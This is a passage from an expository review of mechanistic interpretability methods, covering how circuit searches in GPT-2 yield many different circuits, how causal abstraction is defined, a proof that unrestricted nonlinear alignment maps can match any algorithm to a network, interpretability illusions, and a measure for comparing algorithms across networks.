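| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random selections of these sizes would share. The circuits share 64% of the components that appear in either, so they differ more in how they connect components than in which ones they use.

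On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit's accuracy was above 91%. The penalty contributes a lot to these low overlaps. Without it, two searches with different random starting scores produced circuits for indirect object identification that overlapped by 18.5%.

Other search methods are unstable too. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed the order in which it examined the attention heads in each layer. Another method gave different circuits when they replaced the names in the prompts.

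The results also depend on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. With a third method, Chen and colleagues first looked for circuits that match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, and the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the behaviour therefore seems to rule out many of the alternatives.

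### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search with the overlap penalty 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6% on average. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The researchers conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core. They found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, another small language model, although its circuits averaged only 79.6% accuracy on this task.

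But the 20 circuits are far more alike than they would be by chance. Random selections of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits. The 11 shared edges alone are enough to answer more than 90% of the prompts correctly. Overlap measures count every edge equally, so two circuits can look almost unrelated even if they share the few edges that matter most.

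Starting from these 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a circuit with only three:

1. from the input to the first MLP, a block of hidden units that processes each token separately
2. from that MLP to the value input of attention head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output

This circuit has an accuracy of 86.7%. It is surprising that it works at all, because the head's queries and keys receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the words in the prompt. It may work because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. If the head lowers the score of every word it reads, the score for "John" falls more than the score for "Mary". The circuit could then answer most prompts by a crude form of counting, which may have little to do with how the full model usually finds the answer.

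Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%, well below chance, so the remaining network tends to choose "John". This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, which one cut is enough to break. The edges must interact with the rest of the network in some other way.

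The three edges are also hard to avoid as a group. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the full task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts into two templates and searched for a separate circuit for each. They take this as evidence that even the group isn't essential.

But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, because the correct answer is always the first name in one template and always the second in the other. A circuit that always chooses the first name would score 100% on the first template without working out who received the drink. For the full task, the results suggest that a small core is hard to replace and that many of the edges around it are interchangeable or unnecessary.

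### Does the search find circuits or build them?

There are more than 10^2,000 ways to choose 1,158 edges out of 32,500, and a circuit only has to score one name higher than another. With this much freedom, the search might combine parts of GPT-2 that normally do something else into a circuit that solves the task but doesn't describe how GPT-2 works.

Chen and colleagues argue from the number of possible circuits that a network can have more than one circuit explanation. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the network's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. They then divide the range of possible sums into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and so have nearly the same effect. If there are far more circuits than boxes, some pair in the same box will also share few edges.

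This argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other. They could both be wrong, because the proof assumes that each one agrees with the full network. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of prompts, since every recorded output score at least doubles it. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and each MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. With two scores per prompt, one for each name, 78 prompts give at least as many boxes as circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a box. It makes non-uniqueness plausible, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

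The experiments leave some doubt about whether the two circuits are separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If the second circuit could do the task on its own inside the normal network, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network carries zeros. A useful test would be to remove only the edges unique to one circuit.

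The same problem affects the comparison with backup heads. Chen and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced the task in 2022 found several attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the correct name to the output. Those researchers also found backup heads, which are largely inactive until an experimenter ablates the main heads, and then copy the name instead. Later researchers called this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are different because all of them are active when the model runs normally. But they test each circuit with about 96% of the edges set to zero. This ablation is much larger than the one that activates backup heads, so some of their circuits may rely on components that normally do little.

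The most direct control would be to run the same search on GPT-2 with random weights. If the search still found accurate circuits, it would be creating them rather than finding ones that GPT-2 learned in training. The "Random Init" experiments by Chen and colleagues randomize only the starting scores of the edges and keep GPT-2's trained weights.

Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so having many explanations doesn't require training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several kinds of analysis, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan seemed to find responses to human emotions. The paper recommends testing every explanation against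 explicit alternatives and assessing how uncertain it is.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for features, the individual properties that a model represents. It searched for 175 target features and found none in random versions of two language models, but 11 in a random version of a third. A search without targets produced only one candidate in 600 attempts, a meaningless group of words. However, this method doesn't train anything, so it has less freedom to build a result than a search that adjusts thousands of edge scores.

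*MechRL* (2026) reduces that freedom for circuits. It trains an agent on twelve behaviours to remove edges from a model's graph, and the agent then finds circuits for new behaviours without further training. Because the agent can't adjust itself to a new behaviour, it has less opportunity to build a solution for that behaviour. The paper reports that the circuits contain components already known to matter and pass tests of whether they are necessary and specific to the behaviour.

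Showing that a circuit matters more than random components doesn't show that it is specific to its task, since the model may need the same components for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits made of whole components. Ablating one of these circuits did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, but it damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, because the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

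Sparse autoencoders add another source of randomness. Researchers train these small networks to break a model's activations into a large collection of features. Training starts from random numbers, and different collections can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so two runs with different random seeds may produce different features even when the model and data are identical. A circuit built from these features can therefore also vary with the seed.

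### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even without an overlap penalty, a search can return a different circuit when the prompts change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies three versions of this problem. It uses EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients as the input moves gradually from a reference prompt to the real one.

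New prompts from the same source can lead to a different circuit. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to EAP-IG giving every step equal weight when it averages gradients, even if an edge's activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Suppose two edges each contribute the square of their activation to the output, and both activations rise from 0 to 1. One follows t² and the other √t, where t is the progress from the reference prompt to the real one. Both edges raise the output by 1, but EAP-IG gives them importance scores of 2/3 and 4/3.

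Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step, which gives both edges a score of 1. They tested this on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as they did with EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the variety in published circuits may therefore come from imprecise measurement.

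The second problem is that rephrasing the prompts can change the circuit, and better scoring doesn't solve it. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where the model has to match a verb to its subject. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap therefore didn't show that the models used one circuit for each task.

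The third problem is that a circuit can score well on average but very badly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues think this is mostly harmless, because very bad scores tend to occur when the model barely responds to the difference between the two prompts. Their error score divides the gap between the circuit's response and the model's by the size of the model's response. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.2 but the score is 20, where 0 is perfect.

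The dependence on templates suggests that some alternative circuits may be correct explanations of different computations that people call by the same name, rather than competing explanations of one computation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with a score that is 1 when a circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer and 0 when it does no better than an empty circuit.

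They first mixed prompts from two clearly different tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the two separate circuits. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test even if it combines two mechanisms.

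Rai and colleagues then made variants of individual tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and checked whether the circuit for one variant also worked on the other.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of them does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

A one-way result may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 when the question was about that object but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. In contrast, all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions.

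Edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether two circuits worked on each other's variants. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit did and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. It is therefore risky to infer different mechanisms from different edges, as in the argument from the two GPT-2 circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, controlled changes to the inputs produce circuits that look specialised but are functionally interchangeable. The paper calls this "phantom specialization" and argues that the search is sampling from a large class of equivalent circuits. This fits the picture of a small core with many optional edges. However, interchangeable circuits need only compute the same function, so they could still run different algorithms, as the XOR networks A and B do.

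The number of alternatives may also vary between prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons that seem to cause a language model's answer and tests every subset of each group, using models from three families. The tests often find alternative subsets when the model is uncertain about its answer, and less often when it is confident. One possible reason is that many different small changes can alter an answer the model is uncertain about. The choice of ablation also matters here. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

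## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

A circuit search with enough freedom may build an explanation instead of finding one in the network. Interchange interventions could have the same weakness because they depend on an alignment map, and a complicated enough map might make any network appear to run any algorithm. To see whether this can happen, we need an exact definition of a match between a network and an algorithm.

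### The definition of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition, with its inputs, units and outputs as the variables. An algorithm does too, usually with far fewer variables. An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms. The simplest kind holds one variable at a constant value.

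Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Run(L_i) is the list of values that all the network's variables take after the intervention. We need two translations. The alignment map, τ, turns the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

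τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

The earlier exchange in XOR network A, which set h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), meets this requirement because both routes end at "OR is true, AND is false, the answer is 1".

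*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction specifies this by dividing the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable, with some units possibly left over. τ then reads each variable from its own group. In network A, the groups for OR and AND are the single units h1 and h2.

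In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond this neatly to groups of units. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that solves the hierarchical equality task, which takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier experiments found no groups of units in the trained network that corresponded to the two within-pair comparisons. But when a layer's coordinates were rotated, which mixes the units' values reversibly, these comparisons appeared in separate groups of the new coordinates.

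Most researchers therefore allow the alignment map to have two stages. The first is a reversible recoding that turns the values in each layer into new coordinates. The second computes each of the algorithm's variables from its own group of coordinates. For an interchange intervention, the experimenter recodes the hidden states from both runs, swaps one group of coordinates, reverses the recoding and lets the network continue. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm, relative to a chosen class of recodings, if such a map exists using a recoding from that class, so the answer depends heavily on which class is chosen.

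### A proof that every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
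- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The proof constructs a recoding one layer at a time.

1. Give each hidden state that can occur a code, chosen so that any single coordinate of the code identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are only countably many states, while each coordinate can be any real number.
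2. Read each of the algorithm's variables from its coordinate by lookup. The coordinate identifies the state, the state identifies the input, and the input determines the variable.
3. List the new codes that interchange interventions can create by combining coordinates from different states. No ordinary input produces them, so the recoding is still free to send them anywhere.
4. Assign each new code a hidden state from which the rest of the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Such states are uncountably many, so there are always enough unused ones to keep the recoding reversible.
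5. Move on to the next layer, using the spare coordinate to carry along a record of the earlier variables.

The match depends mostly on the fourth step, because the map contains the algorithm's answer to every exchange. The network only has to turn a suitable hidden state into an output.

We can carry this out on the variant of network A with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y) and output h1 − 3h2. This network passes every test for "OR and not AND", and its four inputs produce four different hidden states. Suppose we want to show that it runs B's algorithm instead, with the variables P ("x and not y") and Q ("y and not x"). We give the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for P and the second for Q. P is true when its coordinate is 2, and Q is true when its coordinate is 3. An interchange intervention takes the two coordinates from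 two inputs, and B's algorithm predicts these answers:

| Input that supplies P | Q from 0, 0 | Q from 1, 0 | Q from 0, 1 | Q from 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal contains the network's ordinary runs, which are already correct. Of the other twelve combinations, five need the answer 1. We can assign them the hidden states (5, 0), (6, 0), ..., (9, 0), which give outputs from 5 to 9. The other seven need the answer 0, and we can assign them the states (0, 5) to (0, 11), which give negative outputs. The network now passes all 32 interventions for B's algorithm as well. Requiring the recoding to be smooth wouldn't prevent this, because a smooth reversible map of the plane can send any sixteen points to any other sixteen.

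With unlimited recodings, then, a single parameter setting can belong to the implementation sets of two competing algorithms, and these tests can't distinguish between them. But no recoding, however complicated, can match the original network A to B's algorithm, because A breaks the second condition. It has the same hidden state for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the base is (1, 0), B's algorithm predicts 1 when P comes from (1, 0) and 0 when P comes from (0, 1), but the network can't respond differently to two identical states.

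It therefore matters how often real networks meet the conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct. ReLU layers can merge inputs, but they found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million inputs to their equality network. The third condition can fail in language models because some may be unable to produce certain tokens, though this seems rare. The fifth is the hardest to meet, since few networks are right about everything.

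### Perfect scores for untrained language models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map by gradient descent so that the network's answers after each exchange match the algorithm's. They compared maps that use individual units, linear maps (rotations and reflections) and nonlinear maps. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks, which become more powerful with more or wider layers. All scores are interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) on exchanges not used to train the map.

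Their first network, which had three layers of 16 units, solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were easier to find in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so a researcher using them would have missed this apparent difference. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

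The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their map, which scored above 99% when fitted to 1,000 training examples but at most 55% when fitted to 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign that they are contrived. That is fair for this algorithm, but not for the other two on the same task, whose maps were learnable.

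The language-model experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The candidate algorithm chooses the recipient using one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but with a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The small trained models scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions.

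The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. How early its IIA became high depended on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA of the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only after full training |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect later in training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | high even early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
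| Nonlinear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. They also fail the formal definition, which includes the case of no intervention, where the algorithm names the right person and an untrained model doesn't. The same failure occurs when an input is exchanged with itself, because the recoding and its inverse cancel and the model gives its usual answer. An untrained model can therefore reach a perfect IIA only if the test contains few or no exchanges of this kind. Reports of IIA should always include the network's ordinary accuracy, because an IIA well above that accuracy suggests that the map itself has learned to do the task. Linear maps can do this too, since in some of these experiments their IIA was also higher than the model's accuracy.

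### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers of mind had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. An open system is one exposed to outside influences, which Putnam assumed keep it from ever being in exactly the same state twice.

Suppose a rock passes through the states s1, s2, s3 and s4, and an automaton runs through A, B, A, B. We can define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, so it seems to implement the automaton. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Putnam used the rock argument against the theory that to have a mind is to run the right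 program. Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings describe only what actually happened. An automaton's rules also cover what would have happened from other states or with other inputs, and nothing about the rock ensures that it would have followed them. To implement the automaton, a system must be one that would have followed the rules in those cases too. Chalmers saw that this wasn't enough for simple automata, because a system that gives the right outputs and keeps a record of its inputs would still implement every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. He therefore proposed that computations have states with several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must influence each other as the components do.

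Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, at least for values that some input can produce. Sutter and colleagues' construction passes these tests, so this part of Chalmers's reply no longer prevents trivial matches. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than earlier ones. It is weaker than Putnam's in one respect, because it requires a network that solves the task and keeps its inputs distinct, and rocks and walls don't do either. A network that keeps its inputs distinct is much like Chalmers's system with a record of its inputs.

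The requirement of separate parts is more useful, but its effect depends on what counts as a part. In the recoded XOR network, P and Q have separate coordinates, but each coordinate depends on both hidden units. Changing P alone sometimes requires changing one unit and sometimes both, by amounts that depend on their current values. If the parts must be units or groups of units, Chalmers's condition rules out this mapping, but it also rules out the rotation that revealed the two comparisons in the trained equality network. Most researchers regard that result as a real discovery, so the disagreement is about which recodings to allow.

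### Linear maps and simple maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear recodings. The proof requires placing thousands of combinations one at a time, which a linear recoding of 16 units can't do because it has at most 256 adjustable numbers. Another reason to prefer linear recodings is that the next layer begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so the network can easily use information that is available linearly. Geiger and colleagues list linear results for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks.

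But some networks use nonlinear codes. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The same symbol in two positions then lies on the same line, and no linear map can separate the two positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model, but this is weak evidence against such codes because most of the searches used linear methods. Linearity is also less restrictive than it may sound, since a linear map can isolate the plane that contains one of the circles used for modular addition, even though the angle on the circle is a nonlinear function of its coordinates.

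Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables it doesn't. The Pythia results seem to favor linear maps, because the IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. Training seems to reduce the complexity required, since the largest Pythia model needed an eight-layer map at first and only one or two layers later. This drop is informative even though every model eventually reaches a perfect score with some map. An untrained copy of the network is a natural baseline. If a map of a given size works equally well on the trained and untrained networks, its success is little evidence of what training produced.

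It is harder to say how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models that learn to predict a property from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may learn the property itself, while a weak one may miss information the network uses. Proposed solutions included testing probes on arbitrary labels and measuring their description length, but none became standard. The size of a map also depends on how one builds it, so a variable that requires a complicated reversible neural network might require only a simple map from another family. A low score is also ambiguous, as the algorithm that copies the first object shows.

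### Dormant pathways

Even with a linear map, researchers can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an "interpretability illusion". Intervening on such a variable can still change the network's answer in the expected way, by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

For example, let a network have three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and let its output be 2·h2 + h3. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from h3, because the output doesn't use h1 and h2 is always zero.

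Suppose an experimenter claims that the network stores x along the diagonal between h1 and h2. The diagonal component depends on h1 + h2, which is 1 for the base input x = 1 and 5 for the source input x = 5. To raise the sum by 4 without changing the difference between the units, the intervention adds 2 to each. This gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, while h3 remains 1. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as expected if the claim were true. The intervention takes the information from h1, which is unused, and passes it to the output through h2, which is otherwise dormant. The same calculation works for any two values of x.

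Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that this doesn't have to be a problem. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue that such illusions may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate interventions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. Changing parts of a hidden state that have no effect on the output also doesn't by itself make an intervention wrong, and such changes are hard to avoid when information is spread across many units.

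Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. The diagonal gives an experimenter complete control over the output. But if we set h1 and h2 to zero, the output is still x, so the network doesn't need them. If we set only h3 to zero, the output is always 0. Someone who wants to steer the network can use the diagonal, while someone who wants to know how it normally computes x should look at h3. Interchange interventions alone don't distinguish the diagonal from h3, but ablation does in this case, and so does checking whether h2 ever has a value like 2 in an ordinary run.

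The second check isn't always available. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in which the pathway to the output is active in normal use. For example, a language model might correctly choose "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. We could add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Replacing a male subject's value along the combined direction with a female subject's then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

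They call the result a parasite feature, which combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, even though the two are separate in the model. They report finding parasite features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition in pretrained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

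Ordinary runs would reveal the mismatch in the gender example, since the unaltered model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" and the algorithm predicts "are". If an algorithm gets every answer right, though, ordinary runs can't reveal a parasite feature in it.

### Does the match extend to new inputs?

Generalisation is a more promising test. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map built in the theorem's proof is an extreme form of overfitting. In another experiment on indirect object identification, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, and IIA was low. The successful maps had generalised to new combinations of familiar names, but not to unfamiliar names.

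Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply but leave the definition of implementation unchanged. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, because each map would let an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm describes. However, they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the hierarchical equality task that has two intermediate variables. One holds the final answer and passes it to the output. The other records whether the first pair matches but doesn't affect the output. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out by checking whether the two variables agree. This gives a reversible recoding under which the circuit appears to compare each pair separately and then compare the results.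 The circuit passes every interchange intervention because reversing the recoding performs that last comparison, which produces a new final answer after each exchange.

Geiger and colleagues object to this description because it won't help to predict anything new. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. A good explanation of a network should support similar predictions about unfamiliar inputs or the effects of further training. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

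This is a reasonable standard for networks with open-ended tasks, but it requires deciding which new inputs are relevant. Nobody would expect a map trained on English names to work for every string of letters. A map can also fail because it was trained on too few examples to find a variable that the network uses. Even on familiar inputs, the score depends on how the experimenter chooses the interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that exchanging each variable with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than exchanging it with probability 0.5, and argues that researchers should report this choice with the score.

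XOR on bits has only four possible inputs, so there are no new ones to test. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more one could demand of an explanation of such a narrowly defined behaviour. One could hold out some of the exchanges. If we fit the recoding for B's algorithm to nine of the twelve mixed combinations in the table, it contains no information about the other three, so its answers for them depend on how we happened to fill in the rest of the plane. The map for "OR and not AND", which reads one variable from each hidden unit, needs no fitting and gets all of them right.

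## How can two networks be shown to run the same algorithm?

The tests in the last two sections start with a candidate explanation and check whether a network fits it. We can also compare two networks directly to check whether they run the same algorithm, without first identifying it. If this worked, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one that would take too many resources to analyze in detail.

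In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call this problem interpretive equivalence. They consider two algorithms equivalent if they have the same implementation set, meaning that any network that runs one also runs the other. This resembles Yanofsky's definition of an algorithm as a set of programs, but Sun and Toneva also try to measure equivalence.

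### Comparing networks with their own variants

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, samples some of them:

1. Make variants of both networks by altering components outside the circuit for the task. These components shouldn't affect the answer, so each variant should still run the original's algorithm.
2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, run them on the same inputs and record their hidden representations, meaning the activations inside their layers.
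3. Measure the distance between two sets of representations by finding the linear map that best predicts one from the other. Do this in both directions and keep the larger error.
4. Score 1 if the two variants of network 1 are at least as close to each other as the first of them is to the variant of network 2. Otherwise, score 0.
5. Repeat the comparison with the networks' roles reversed, and add the two scores.
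6. Repeat everything with new variants and calculate the average total, s, which is between 0 and 2. Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two implementation sets are identical, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s and Congruity are both about 1. If a network's own variants are always closer, s is 2 and Congruity is 0.

The XOR networks show why the procedure needs variants. The table lists the total squared error, over the four bit pairs, of the best linear map between network A's hidden units and those of each of three other networks.

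| Network compared with A | Predicting it from A | Predicting A from it | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Rescaling or reordering units adds no error, because a linear map can undo either change. The network with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y) also does "OR and not AND", but no linear map matches it to A exactly. An error of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, but it helps to know that B, which runs a different algorithm, has an error ten times as large.

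But adding the two scores can hide a difference. Suppose network 1's variants are nearly identical, while network 2's are each 10 units away from them, in directions at right angles to one another. Network 2's variants are then about 14 units apart, so each is closer to network 1's variants than to the others from network 2. One comparison always scores 1 and the other 0, which gives a perfect Congruity of 1. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the difference.

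### Six ways to detect a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. They wrote six procedures in RASP, a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformers.

| Procedure | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort, subtract neighbouring numbers, check that all differences are equal | sorting |
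| 2. Sort in descending order, add each number's position, check that all results are equal | sorting |
| 3. Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, check that all sums are equal | sorting |
| 4. Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | sorting |
| 5. Check for two equal numbers, add each entry to the next, check that all sums are equal | counting |
| 6. Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, check for repeats | counting |

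For each procedure, they trained 100 networks with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. The training required that swapping values inside a network have the same effect as the corresponding swap in the compiled program. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. This figure depends on the choice of test lists. Only about 0.04% of random lists contain every number once, so a network that always answered "no" would be right on nearly all random lists.

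Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflects degrees of similarity. This fits the earlier point that algorithms can be nested, since the first four procedures are different algorithms in full detail but the same one when described only as "sort, then check".

The test is less demanding than it may seem, because training forces all networks for one procedure to contain the same intermediate values, which builds in some of their similarity. Networks that learned to sort without this constraint might represent the sorted list in very different ways. The procedures also differ slightly in function, at least as Sun and Toneva describe them. Procedure 1 would accept a list of ten fives, because all the differences are zero, while procedure 6 would reject it.

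### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a circuit for this task, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. They then compared the models' representations of 200 sentences.

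The last column of the table converts Congruity into the share of comparisons in which a network's own variants were closer, assuming that share was at least half.

| Comparison | Average Congruity | Own variants closer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and counting | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | 94% |
| Different sorting procedures | 0.43 | 79% |
| Models within one family | 0.73 in one family, 0.92 in the other | 64% and 54% |

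Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, studying the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. Contrary to the overall pattern, Pythia-160M was similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the heads that copy names may be similar in these models.

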